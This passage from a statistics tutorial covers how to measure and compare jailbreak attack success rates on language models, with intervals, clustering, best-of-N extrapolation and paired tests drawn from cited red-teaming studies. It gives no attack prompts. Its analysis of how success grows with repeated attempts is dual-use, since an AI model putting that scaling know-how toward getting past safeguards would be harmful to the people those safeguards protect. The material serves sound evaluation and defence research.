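Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these intervals on simulated benchmarks with known true rates. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation.) They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate they generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 data sets, and counted how often each interval contained the true rate. They repeated the whole exercise five times.

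With 100 questions, the nominal 95% normal intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse on smaller data sets. Bootstrap intervals also had lower coverage than stated. The Wilson and Beta intervals stayed close to their stated coverage at every size, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either one. They advise against Clopper–Pearson in ordinary use because its intervals are wider than necessary.

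They also accept that the normal approximation is fine once n is large enough. But they note that it is hard to say in advance how large that is, and that the alternatives are just as easy to compute and no worse on large data sets. With 640 successes in 1,000 requests, the normal and Wilson intervals both run from about 61% to 67%.

The simulation somewhat favours the Beta interval because it draws the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the interval uses as its prior, which guarantees average coverage of exactly 95%. Bowyer and colleagues repeated the test with other distributions and found that the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than normal-approximation intervals.

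A bigger limitation for jailbreak research is that 92.5% is an average over true rates from 0 to 1, while a safety team with a well-defended model deals with true rates near zero. The exact coverage at any particular true rate is the sum of the probabilities of all the counts whose intervals contain that rate. With 50 requests, the nominal 95% intervals have the following coverage.

| True rate | Normal | Wilson | Beta posterior | Clopper–Pearson |
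|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 64% | 92% | 92% | 98% |
| 0.35% | 16% | 84% | 84% | 99% |

The normal interval fails so badly because it misses the true rate whenever there are no successes, which happens 36% of the time at a true rate of 2% and 84% of the time at 0.35%. The Wilson and Beta intervals fail at a true rate of 0.35% because even one success pushes their lower limits just above that rate.

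The Clopper–Pearson interval is built so that each end misses the true rate at most 2.5% of the time, which guarantees at least 95% coverage for every true rate and every n. It is slightly wider, about 28 points instead of 26 in the example of 32 successes. The extra width is worth accepting if a developer plans to promise that an ASR is below some limit, or if a release decision depends on the ASR. For a table of mid-range rates in a research paper, Wilson is the better default.

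Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) used Clopper–Pearson for a similarly low rate in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*. Their detector raises an alarm when a stream of attack prompts seems to come from an unfamiliar method. In one test it raised 10 false alarms in 2,425 streams (0.4%), and they report a 95% upper bound of 0.7%. However, the Clopper–Pearson guarantee assumes independent outcomes, and these streams were not fully independent because the same prompt could appear in several of them.

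### What repeated attempts add

The same problem arises in jailbreak experiments that try each request several times. Suppose n requests each get m attempts, and request i has its own success probability $p_i$. The natural estimate of the one-attempt ASR is the average over requests of $\hat p_i$, the share of request i's m attempts that succeeded.

Each $\hat p_i$ varies for two reasons. The draw of requests might have produced an easier or harder one, which contributes $\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$. The attempts at that request might also have been lucky or unlucky. One attempt has variance $p_i(1-p_i)$, and averaging m independent attempts divides this by m. The two contributions add, and averaging over n independent requests divides the total by n:

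$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\alpha)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}{n}+\frac{E[p_i(1-p_i)]}{nm}.$$

Making more attempts per request shrinks only the second term. When m = 1, the two numerators sum to α(1 − α) regardless of the mix of easy and hard requests, so the ordinary intervals work for single attempts.

If an attack succeeds with probability 0.9 on half of 100 requests and 0.1 on the other half, the average success probability is 0.5, the variance between requests is 0.16, and the average variance within a request is 0.09. With one attempt per request, the standard error is √(0.25/100), or 5.0 points. With ten attempts per request, it is √(0.169/100), or 4.1 points. More attempts cannot reduce it below √(0.16/100), or 4.0 points.

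Treating the 1,000 attempts as independent would give a standard error of √(0.25/1,000), or 1.6 points, and a 95% interval about 6 points wide when it should be about 16. In this example, 1,000 attempts provide only as much information about the ASR as 148 independent ones.

The correct standard error is the standard deviation of the n per-request success rates $\hat p_i$, divided by √n. It already includes variation both between requests and between attempts at the same request. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends this calculation and suggests repeating attempts only until the within-request part of the variance is small compared with the between-request part. If success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, making two attempts per request instead of one cuts the variance by a third, four attempts cut it by half, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds.

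If trying a new request takes the same effort as retrying an old one, trying a new one always improves the estimate of one-attempt ASR more. In the example, 200 requests tried once give a standard error of 3.5 points, which is lower than for 100 requests tried ten times each. But good test requests are scarce because someone has to write and check each one, so repeated attempts are a reasonable way to get a more precise estimate from a fixed set.

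If the claim concerns only those 100 requests, the first term disappears, and the standard error is 3.0 points with one attempt and 0.9 with ten.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* advises against setting the target model's temperature to zero to remove the within-request variance, because this changes the quantity under study and can raise the remaining variance. In its example, a model answers true-or-false questions with success probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature zero, it always gives its more likely answer, so every probability becomes 0 or 1 and the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. In a second example, the average score moves from 67% to 75%.

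Pooling repeated attempts also makes the upper limit too low when there are no successes. If 100 requests get ten attempts each and all fail, pooling the attempts gives a Clopper–Pearson upper limit of 0.4%. Yet if 2% of requests in the population succeeded every time, a sample of 100 would contain none of them 13% of the time. A safe limit treats each request as one trial, which succeeds if any of its ten attempts succeeds. No successes in 100 such trials gives an upper limit of 3.6%. This limit also holds for the one-attempt rate, which can never exceed the any-of-10 rate.

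### Outcomes that share something else

Attempts at one request are an example of a cluster, a group of outcomes that tend to rise and fall together. Requests can form clusters too, for instance when a test set contains several paraphrases of one task or the same task in ten languages. For N outcomes $y_{ic}$ in clusters c, with overall average ȳ, the clustered standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(y_{ic}-\bar y)\Big)^2}.$$

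The inner sum adds up how far the outcomes in one cluster lie above or below average. Positive and negative deviations partly cancel when the outcomes are unrelated, but they cancel less when the outcomes move together, which makes the squared total and the standard error larger. If all the outcomes in each cluster are identical, each cluster counts as a single observation. When every request has the same number of attempts and the request is the cluster, the formula matches the calculation from per-request rates, apart from a negligible n/(n − 1) factor.

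*Adding Error Bars to Evals* compared clustered and ordinary standard errors on real benchmark results. The clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on a reading test with several questions about each passage, 1.88 times on a set of maths problems translated into many languages, and only 1.10 times on another reading test. The size of the correction therefore varies widely and is hard to guess without computing it.

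Even weak correlation within clusters adds noticeable uncertainty when the clusters are big. Suppose 100 requests fall into ten topics of ten, and any two outcomes in the same topic have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the success rate grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, which raises a standard error of 5.0 percentage points to 6.9.

The cluster bootstrap does the same job by resampling. The researcher draws whole clusters with replacement until there are as many as in the original data, keeps every outcome in each one, and recalculates the rate. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated rates gives the interval. The method is convenient when the final number is more complicated than an average.

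Neither method is reliable with only a few clusters, because both estimate the variation from only a few numbers. Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered questions and found that even the clustered normal intervals fell short of their stated coverage on small data sets. Only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster reached its stated coverage. That model also generated the data, so the caveat about the earlier simulation applies here too.

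### Choosing the cluster

The right cluster depends on what the outcomes share and how broadly the claim is meant to generalize. If outcomes share only a request, because each request was attempted several times, the request is the cluster.

If a test set covers only some of the possible topics, with several requests on each, and the team wants to generalise to other topics, the topic is the cluster. Each topic is resampled whole, with all its requests and attempts, so there is no need to cluster by request as well. If the topics are a complete list, such as every category in a company's usage policy, there are no other topics to generalise to, so the team should keep all the topics and resample requests within each one.

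In a study of defences, the attack method can be the cluster. Qian and colleagues added each of two versions of their detector to an existing safety filter and measured how many more successful attacks the combination blocked. The test data contained 1,729 successful attack prompts, counting repeats, from only ten sources, each of which was one attack method applied to one target model. Because the detectors are meant for attack methods nobody has seen yet, Qian and colleagues resampled the ten sources 5,000 times, keeping each source's results together.

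Adding the first detector to one filter blocked 7.4 percentage points more attacks than the filter alone (interval 3.3 to 11.8), and adding the second blocked 10.0 points more (4.1 to 16.1). Qian and colleagues do not claim that the second detector is better, because the intervals overlap and they computed none for the paired difference of 2.6 points. They are right not to, although overlapping intervals alone do not rule out a difference. Both detectors faced the same ten sources, so an interval for the paired difference could be much narrower than the separate intervals suggest. Ten sources is also a small number of clusters for any bootstrap.

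The fourth common candidate is the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. Some methods run one random search and apply the result to every request, so a lucky run raises the success rate across the whole test set. In the simplest model, with n requests and R complete runs of the method, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{request}}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{R}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{nR}.$$

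If runs differ from one another with a standard deviation of 5 points, a study with a single run has a standard error of at least 5 points, however many requests it uses. Five runs reduce that part of the error to 2.2 points. Data from a single run can't reveal this variation, because the run's random effect is the same in every row. When several runs use the same requests, the analysis has to account for variation both between requests and between runs, and clustering by request or by run alone leaves one of these out.

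Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) ran four attack methods with five seeds each. In most configurations, the ASR differed between seeds by up to 20 percentage points, and in one it differed by 50 points under a strict rule for counting successes. They used only ten requests, so one changed outcome moves the ASR by ten points, and these spreads probably exaggerate how much the seed matters.

### Estimating an any-of-K rate

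If a team makes exactly K attempts at each request and records whether any succeeded, each request yields a single 0 or 1. The any-of-K ASR is then an ordinary proportion of the n requests, so the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals apply directly.

With more than K attempts per request the team can do better. Suppose request i had $s_i$ successes in m attempts, with m at least K. Any K of those attempts form a valid any-of-K trial, so the team can average over all the ways of choosing them. The share of choices that contain only failures is the number of ways to pick K attempts from the $m-s_i$ failures, divided by the number of ways to pick K from all m. The estimate is therefore

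$$\widehat{\mathrm{ASR}}_K=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-\frac{\binom{m-s_i}{K}}{\binom{m}{K}}\right].$$

This estimator comes from research on code generation, where it estimates the chance that at least one of K programs written by a model works. It is unbiased, meaning its average over repeated studies equals the true any-of-K rate. If two of ten attempts succeed and K = 5, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five attempts contain only failures, so the request scores 1 − 56/252, or about 78%.

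Putting the observed rate into the formula for repeated attempts gives an estimate that is too low on average for K above 1. With the observed rate of 0.2 and K = 5, the formula gives 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. A request whose true rate is small will often show no successes in m attempts, and the formula then gives zero for every K.

Extra attempts reduce the standard error of the any-of-10 ASR more than they did for the one-attempt rate. In the example with success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the any-of-10 ASR has a standard error of 3.8 points if each request gets exactly ten attempts, and it falls towards 1.7 points as the number of attempts grows. The standard error again comes from treating the per-request values in the square brackets as n independent numbers.

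The estimator requires independent, interchangeable attempts. It does not suit a method that learns from its failures, because attempt 30 then depends on the 29 before it, and the method would not produce an arbitrary subset of ten attempts as a run. Evaluating such a method requires complete, separate runs of K attempts.

The one-attempt ASR cannot replace this estimate, because the any-of-K ASR also depends on how much difficulty varies between requests. In the example, the one-attempt ASR is 50% and the any-of-10 ASR is 83%. If every request had p = 0.5, the one-attempt ASR would also be 50%, but the any-of-10 ASR would be 99.9%.

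### Predicting success at budgets nobody tested

The unbiased estimator works only up to K = m. An attacker may make a thousand attempts when the tester could make only a hundred, and estimating beyond m requires an assumption about the requests that have not yet succeeded. The SABER method, from *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), assumes that the success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves from 0 to 1 with two shape parameters, here u and v.

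Under this assumption, the share of requests that survive K attempts is

$$1-\mathrm{ASR}_K=\frac{\Gamma(u+v)\,\Gamma(v+K)}{\Gamma(v)\,\Gamma(u+v+K)}\approx\frac{\Gamma(u+v)}{\Gamma(v)}\,K^{-u},$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. For large K the surviving share shrinks as a power of K, and u sets the speed.

SABER works in three steps. The tester makes m attempts at every request and counts the successes. A maximum-likelihood fit to those counts then gives estimates of u and v. Unlike the shortcut, the fit allows for the possibility that a request with no successes in 100 attempts has a small but positive probability. Finally, the tester scales up from the any-of-m rate already measured:

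$$\widehat{\mathrm{ASR}}_K=1-(1-\mathrm{ASR}_m)\left(\frac{m}{K}\right)^{\hat u}.$$

If 60% of requests have succeeded within 100 attempts and û is 0.3, the share that has not succeeded falls from 40% to about 20% by the thousandth attempt, because it is multiplied by 0.1^0.3, or about one half. The predicted any-of-1,000 ASR is therefore about 80%.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 HarmBench requests, using all twelve combinations of three attack methods, two target models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted the any-of-1,000 ASR with an average error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for the shortcut. Its largest error was about 6 points (82.5% predicted, 88.6% measured). Nine of the twelve predictions were too low, so SABER's output is not a reliable upper limit.

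The experiments also show why large budgets matter. On GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM had a higher ASR than simple text augmentation at one attempt, but augmentation had overtaken it by 15 attempts. At 1,000 attempts, one of the judges put augmentation's ASR at 93% and ADV-LLM's at 75%. Both rankings can be correct because ASR at one attempt and ASR at 1,000 attempts are different estimands.

The average error of 1.66 points is small, but it leaves out uncertainty about other requests because the predictions and the measured rates concern the same 159 requests. The published confidence interval for the scaled-up estimate also omits this uncertainty, since it reflects uncertainty in û but treats the measured any-of-m rate as exact. In the 60% example, that rate has a standard error of about 3.9 points if the 159 requests are a sample from a larger population, which adds roughly 2 points of standard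 error to the prediction.

The Beta assumption is the main weakness. Under a Beta distribution, no request has a success probability of exactly zero, so every request eventually succeeds. Some requests may never succeed, and a hundred attempts cannot identify them. A request with a success probability of 0.0005 has a 95% chance of no successes in 100 attempts, so it usually looks the same as one that can never succeed, but it has a 39% chance of at least one success in 1,000. The data therefore provide almost no information about how many requests are of each kind, and any estimate depends on the assumed curve. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) fitted a Beta model with an added group of requests that never succeed, found that it did not match even the rates already measured, and drew no conclusions beyond 100 attempts.

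SABER also assumes that attempts are independent and that each request has a fixed success probability, which excludes methods that adapt between attempts. The fitted curve applies only to one combination of method, target model, judge and request population, so the tester has to refit it if any of these changes. A sensible check is to fit SABER to the first 20 attempts, predict the any-of-100 rate, and compare the prediction with the measured rate. If the fit fails this check, it should not be used to predict the any-of-1,000 rate, and even if it passes, its predictions beyond 100 attempts may be wrong.

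### Requiring success every time

An any-of-K rate favors the method. Some researchers prefer the opposite rule and count a request only if all k trials succeed, because an attack that works once in ten tries is not very dependable. The same reasoning about choosing attempts gives an unbiased estimator of this rate, the average of $\binom{s_i}{k}/\binom{m}{k}$ over requests. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the all-of-10 rate is 17%. The same set of responses can therefore truthfully give a success rate of 17%, 50% or 83%, depending on the rule.

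Monteuuis and colleagues measured how far published rates might fall if the judge had to return a verdict of "harmful" k times in a row. Raising k from 1 to 10 lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 points across 11 combinations of method, target model and judge, but the order of the methods stayed the same.

Monteuuis and colleagues attribute the whole drop to randomness in the judge rather than to unreliable attacks. When they set the judge's temperature to zero, so that it always gave the same label to the same response, the ASR was identical for k = 1 and k = 10. Ten requests are too few to say how large the drop would be on another test set. A team that uses a model as its judge should report the judge's temperature and, if it is above zero, label at least some responses more than once to see how often the verdict changes. Setting the temperature to zero makes the labels repeatable but does not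 correct errors the judge makes consistently.

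## How much data does it take to show that one method beats another?

Suppose T succeeds on 60 of 100 requests and C on 50, with one attempt per request and a judge the team trusts. The Wilson intervals are 50% to 69% for T and 40% to 60% for C. Each interval describes only one method, so the team needs a separate interval to show how large the difference $\alpha_T-\alpha_C$ could be.

### Why overlapping intervals mislead

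Readers of a results table often check whether two confidence intervals overlap. If two 95% intervals don't overlap, the difference is significant at the 0.05 level, but it can also be significant when they do overlap.

The reason is that independent errors partly cancel. If each rate has a margin of error of 10 points, the intervals separate only when the gap exceeds 20 points. But a single study is unlikely to put T's rate far too high and C's far too low, so the margin for the difference is √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points. Any gap between 14 and 20 points is therefore significant even though the intervals overlap. For example, with success rates of 65% and 50% on separate sets of 100 requests, the Wilson intervals are 55% to 74% and 40% to 60%, which overlap. The interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 29 points, and p is 0.03.

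Overlapping confidence intervals don't show that two methods are equal either. To show that, the team would need a confidence interval for the difference that contains only small values.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives an invented example of how raw scores can mislead. One model leads by about 3 points on a coding test and a multilingual maths test, and the other leads by 2.5 points on a third test. Although the first model wins two of the three tests, only the second model's lead, measured on 5,000 questions, has a confidence interval that excludes zero (1.2 to 3.8 points).

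### The unpaired test

If the two methods faced different requests, or if only the totals survive, the team has to treat the two rates as independent. The standard error of the difference is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{unpaired}}=\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_T(1-\hat p_T)}{n_T}+\frac{\hat p_C(1-\hat p_C)}{n_C}}.$$

If one method succeeds on 60% of requests and another on 50%, with 100 requests each, the standard error of the 10-point lead is 7.0 points. The 95% interval for the lead therefore runs from about −4 to 24 points, so the data are compatible with no lead and with a lead of 20 points. Dividing the lead by its standard error gives a z-score of about 1.4, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.16.

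As with a single rate, the normal approximation is unreliable for small samples. In small-sample simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, its intervals contained the true difference far less often than they should have. One alternative is Newcombe's interval, which combines the two Wilson intervals. In this example it gives −4 to 23 points, so the choice of interval makes little difference with 100 mid-range outcomes per method.

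### McNemar's test

When both methods were tested on the same 100 requests, the totals leave out useful information. The two sets of results below both give 60% for one method and 50% for the other.

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 40 | 48 |
| Only T succeeds | 20 | 12 |
| Only C succeeds | 10 | 2 |
| Neither succeeds | 30 | 38 |
| Exact p-value | 0.10 | 0.013 |
| 95% interval for T's lead | −0.6 to 20.6 points | 2.9 to 17.1 points |

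The p-values come from McNemar's exact test, which is the coin-toss calculation from the first section under its usual name. Let b be the number of requests on which only T succeeds and c the number on which only C does. The p-value is the probability that b + c fair coin tosses split at least as unevenly as the data did:

$$p=2\sum_{k=\max(b,c)}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac12\right)^{b+c},$$

with a maximum of 1. A 12-to-2 split of 14 tosses is much more surprising than a 20-to-10 split of 30, although T leads by ten requests in both.

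Many researchers switch to a chi-squared approximation when there are plenty of disagreements. *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* (2026), a study of sabotage in teams of coding models, uses the exact version below 25 disagreements and the approximation above that. There is little reason to switch, because a computer can do the exact calculation for any number of disagreements a jailbreak study is likely to produce.

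The interval comes from the differences on individual requests. Each difference is +1 if only T succeeds, −1 if only C does and 0 otherwise. Their average is (b − c)/n, the gap between the two success rates, and its standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\frac1n\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

This gives 5.4 points for the first set and 3.6 for the second, against 7.0 for the unpaired calculation. Pairing helps because the methods tend to succeed on the same easy requests and fail on the same hard ones. If a test set contains many easy requests, both rates go up and the difference stays about the same. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* calls this a "free" reduction in variance because it requires no extra attempts.

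The gain from pairing depends on how often the methods agree. If two methods with success rates of 60% and 50% succeeded independently of each other, they would disagree on half the requests, and pairing would gain nothing. If they disagreed more often, because T worked mostly on requests where C failed, the paired interval would be wider than the unpaired one. The paired analysis is still the correct one whenever both methods were tested on the same requests.

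The exact test keeps the false-positive rate at or below 5% with any number of requests, but the interval is only approximate. For example, if the methods never disagree on 30 requests, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. Bowyer and colleagues found that the non-Bayesian intervals they tried for paired data fell well short of their stated coverage on small samples, and they recommend a Bayesian model of the paired outcomes.

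A Bayesian analysis also gives the probability that T is better. If we assume beforehand that every mix of the four outcomes in the table is equally plausible, that probability is 96% for the first set and 99.6% for the second. Both figures depend on this prior, which does not account for evidence such as a long record of new methods failing to beat old ones.

### Checking a published table

Most papers publish totals without the result for each request, so a reader cannot run McNemar's test. The totals still limit the test's possible outcomes.

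A 5-to-0 split has a p-value of 0.0625, and a 6-to-0 split has a p-value of 0.031. A lead of five or fewer requests therefore cannot be significant under this test, however large the test set is. In the eight-method comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, the top two methods on one target model succeeded on 25 and 23 of the 50 requests. Even if the first method succeeded on every request that the second did, the split would be 2 to 0 and p would be 0.5.

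Sometimes the totals alone are enough to show significance. In the same study, rewriting beat DeepInception by 32 requests to 16 before the researchers changed the number of responses. Even if the two methods never succeeded on the same request, which is the least favourable case for rewriting, p would be about 0.03. After the change, DeepInception led by 33 to 8, which is significant however the successes overlapped. The choice of requests is therefore unlikely to explain the reversal. But each method had only one run under each protocol, so these p-values don't account for luck that affects a whole run.

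### Several attempts per request

If each request gets several attempts, the team should not enter the attempts in McNemar's test as separate pairs, because T's third attempt has no natural connection to C's third, and attempts at the same request form a cluster.

The simplest correct analysis averages each method's results within each request and then compares the averages. If T succeeds on four of five attempts at a request and C on two of five, the difference for that request is 0.4. The mean of these differences over all n requests estimates T's lead, and their standard deviation divided by √n is its standard error. If some requests are paraphrases of one another, the clustered standard error is needed instead. For an any-of-K comparison with exactly K attempts per request, each method has a single 0 or 1 per request, so McNemar's test applies directly.

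A permutation test can replace the normal approximation. The team swaps the labels T and C on a random selection of requests, recalculates the average difference, and repeats this several thousand times. The p-value is the share of shuffled data sets whose average difference is at least as large in absolute value as the observed one. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), which compares versions of image-based prompts, averages three attempts per prompt and then applies a within-prompt permutation test.

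A multilevel model is more flexible. It describes each attempt with an equation such as

$$\log\frac{P(\text{success})}{P(\text{failure})}=\mu+\beta x+u_i+v_i x,$$

where x is 1 for method T and 0 for method C. The term $u_i$ makes request i easier or harder for both methods, and $v_i$ lets T's advantage vary between requests. The model assumes that both come from bell curves and estimates how wide those curves are. Leaving out $v_i$ would treat T's advantage as the same on every request, which usually makes the interval too narrow.

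This approach is worth the extra work when requests have unequal numbers of attempts, or when the data include several target models or repeated runs. But β is a difference in log-odds, so to get a difference in success rates, the team has to calculate each method's predicted success rate across the requests and subtract one from the other. If every request has the same number of attempts, comparing averages is easier to check and needs fewer assumptions.

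### How many requests?

To plan a study, the team chooses the smallest lead δ it wants to be able to detect. For a two-sided test at the 0.05 level with 80% power, the number of requests is approximately

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,V}{\delta^2}\approx\frac{7.85\,V}{\delta^2}.$$

The observed lead has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant, and the true lead has to be 0.84 standard errors above that threshold for 80% of studies to find a significant lead. V, the variance contributed by one request, is $\alpha_T(1-\alpha_T)+\alpha_C(1-\alpha_C)$ for an unpaired comparison. For a paired comparison with one attempt each, it is ψ − δ², where ψ is the share of requests on which the methods disagree.

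| Design | 10-point lead | 5-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, rates near 50% | 385 per method | 1,560 per method |
| Paired, 30% disagreement | 230 | 930 |
| Paired, 14% disagreement | 100 | 430 |

Halving the lead roughly quadruples the number of requests needed, because δ is squared. Pairing can reduce that number almost as much as doubling the lead would. Both paired rows use the same requests for T and C, whereas an unpaired study with separate requests for each needs 770 in total to detect a 10-point lead.

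The formula slightly underestimates how many requests a small study needs. With 14% disagreement and 100 requests, a study has only about 14 disagreements to analyse, and the exact test has about 74% power. Reaching 80% power takes about 115 requests. All these figures assume that the team fixes the number of requests in advance and makes a single planned comparison.

The team won't know ψ beforehand, so it can either estimate ψ with a small pilot study or plan for 50% disagreement, which again gives about 385 requests for a 10-point lead. A pilot of 30 requests gives only a rough estimate, so it is sensible to plan for more disagreement than the pilot found.

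When success rates are near zero, a benchmark of 100 requests would rarely reveal that one method is twice as effective as another. On a well-defended model, T might succeed on 4% of requests and C on 2%. An unpaired test needs about 1,140 requests per method to detect that 2-point lead. A paired test needs about 385 even in the best case, where T succeeds on every request that C does.

More attempts per request can also help. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives a version of the formula for this:

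$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\left(\omega^2+\sigma_T^2/m_T+\sigma_C^2/m_C\right)}{\delta^2}.$$

Here ω² is the variance across requests of the true difference between the methods, and $\sigma_T^2$ and $\sigma_C^2$ are the average variances of single attempts. The numbers of attempts per request are $m_T$ and $m_C$, and the two z-values are the 1.96 and 0.84 from before. In the paper's example with 198 questions, going from one attempt to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to 7.5. Unlimited attempts would lower it only to about 6.6, because more attempts don't reduce ω².

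### The test sets researchers use

Most jailbreak test sets are smaller than these calculations require. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, found that the common ones typically contain 100 to 500 harmful requests. Researchers often use only part of a set, and the paper cites evaluations with 159, 100, 50 and 40 requests. Solving the formula for the lead gives the smallest lead that a study of each size can detect with 80% power.

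| Requests | Unpaired, rates near 50% | Paired, 30% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 points | 22 points |
| 100 | 19 points | 15 points |
| 500 | 9 points | 7 points |

Beyer and colleagues concede that quadrupling the number of requests could put a study beyond an academic budget, because some methods need hundreds of thousands of model computations per request. They also accept that a small set is enough when the effect is large, which the table supports. Forty requests are enough to show that a method with a 90% success rate beats one with 30%, but not to rank several methods that all score between 50% and 65%.

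Beyer and colleagues re-examined a paper about OpenAI's o1 model to show how small test sets can weaken a published claim. The paper claimed that o1 improved on existing models by refusing more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones. (This compares target models rather than attack methods, but the statistics are the same.) Beyer and colleagues estimated the counts for o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by measuring a figure in the paper. On 313 harmful requests, o1 responded correctly to 274 and Claude to 247 (p ≈ 0.004). On 250 harmless requests, the counts were 232 and 222 (p ≈ 0.12), so the public data did not establish an improvement there. The improvement on harmful requests was also doubtful, because human checks in the same paper put the two models at 92% and 90% (p ≈ 0.38). Beyer and colleagues say that the paper's overall findings remain sound, but only because it also reports results on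 larger internal test sets.

Their calculation is unpaired, although both models answered the same requests. On the harmless requests, o1 failed 18 times and Claude 28 times. If Claude also failed every request that o1 failed, Claude alone would have failed 10 requests and o1 alone none, and p would be 0.002. If the models never failed on the same request, those counts would be 28 and 18, and p would be about 0.18. The difference is significant if the models shared at least 13 failures. Checking this requires results for each request, because the published totals don't show how many failures were shared.

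### Differences that more requests cannot remove

Even a precise comparison of methods can depend on how they are set up. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on the same 100 requests and the same target model, Llama 3.1 8B, using several reasonable setups that differed in the conversation template, the filter on allowed symbols and the model's numerical precision. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85% with a system prompt and was 47% without one.

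Some of that 14-point range is probably luck. Five independent measurements of a method with a true success rate of 77%, on 100 requests each, would span about 10 points on average, though using the same requests each time should make the range smaller. The effect was bigger in a second case, where mishandling a single whitespace symbol lowered GCG's success rate on Llama 2 from 91% to 63%.

Errors like these matter for comparisons because researchers usually know their own method better than the baseline. If a new method leads GCG by 10 points, a different choice of template might remove the lead, and a larger test set would only give a more precise result from the same flawed comparison. It helps to run every method through the same software and to check that the baseline reproduces its published results. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that researchers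 should also report the best and the average success rate over a stated set of variants of each method. Reporting the average would make it harder for a well-tuned new method to look better only because it was compared with one poor version of an old one.

### Has practice improved?

Two reviews from 2025 suggest that few language-model evaluations analyse their results statistically. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (Machado, Macedo and colleagues, 2025) examined 40 papers on the safety evaluation of language models and found that only 10% used statistical methods to analyse attack success rates. It counted measures such as precision and recall as statistical methods, and it describes methods that account for variability as even rarer. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles about language-model benchmarks in general. Only 16% of those articles used uncertainty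 estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey that discusses the review.

Some papers from 2026 do much better. *0%, 45%, or 99%*, a study of guardrails, compares two versions of each attack on 100 shared prompts, using McNemar's exact test and Wilson intervals. Its smallest significant gap, 52% against 28%, has a p-value of about 0.000003, so 100 prompts were more than enough for effects of that size. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* also uses McNemar's test and corrects for multiple comparisons. *PACE*, which proposes a defence for models that use tools, specifies the same test but does not claim significance from the rates it displays, which is better than implying a significant difference without testing for one.

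Other papers use a test that doesn't fit their data. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports intervals for seven models with 250 prompts each, but compares the models with the Mann–Whitney test, which treats the two sets of results as independent. *Breaking the Assumptions* uses an unpaired chi-squared test on conversations. An unpaired test usually misses some real differences when both sets of results come from the same prompts, and it can also produce false ones when several conversations share a prompt.

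These papers show that suitable tests exist and that some researchers use them, but a handful of examples can't establish how common that is. The most useful change would be for every paper to publish the result for each request, so that readers could run the paired test themselves.

### The smallest difference that matters

A p-value below 0.05 shows only that the lead is unlikely to be zero. With 20,000 requests, a lead of one point can be statistically significant, but few safety teams would switch methods for so small a lead.

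A better procedure starts with a margin, the smallest lead that would change the team's decision. Suppose switching to T is worthwhile only if it is at least 5 points better. The team checks whether the whole 95% interval for the difference lies above 5. The 12-to-2 split fails this check because its interval starts at 2.9 points. T is probably better than C, but the data don't show that it is better by at least 5 points. If the true lead is 10 points and the methods disagree on 14% of requests, it takes about 410 requests to show that the lead exceeds 5 points, compared with about 100 to show that it exceeds zero. More requests are needed because the true lead is only 5 points above the margin, whereas it is 10 points above zero.

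The opposite claim, that two methods are about equally good, also needs positive evidence. The usual approach is to run two one-sided tests, each at the 0.05 level. One tests whether T is worse than C by the margin or more, and the other whether it is better by the margin or more. If the team can reject both possibilities, it can conclude that the methods are equivalent within that margin. An equivalent check is whether the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and +5 points. The level is 90% because each one-sided test leaves 5% in one tail.

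Suppose T is much cheaper than C, and the team tests both on the same 1,000 requests. T alone succeeds on 120 and C alone on 130, so T's success rate is 1 point lower. The 90% interval for the difference runs from −3.6 to 1.6 points. This lies entirely within 5 points of zero, so the methods are equivalent to within that margin and the team can reasonably use the cheaper one. If the team cared only that T was not much worse, it would need to check only the lower limit, which is called a non-inferiority test.

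With 100 requests, a study may fail to show that two methods are equivalent within 5 points even if their observed success rates are identical. If each method succeeds on five requests where the other fails, the observed difference is zero, but the 90% interval is −5.2 to 5.2 points, which extends past the 5-point margin. When the methods are truly equal and disagree on 30% of requests, a study needs about 1,030 requests for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within 5 points, slightly more than it needs to detect a 5-point lead.

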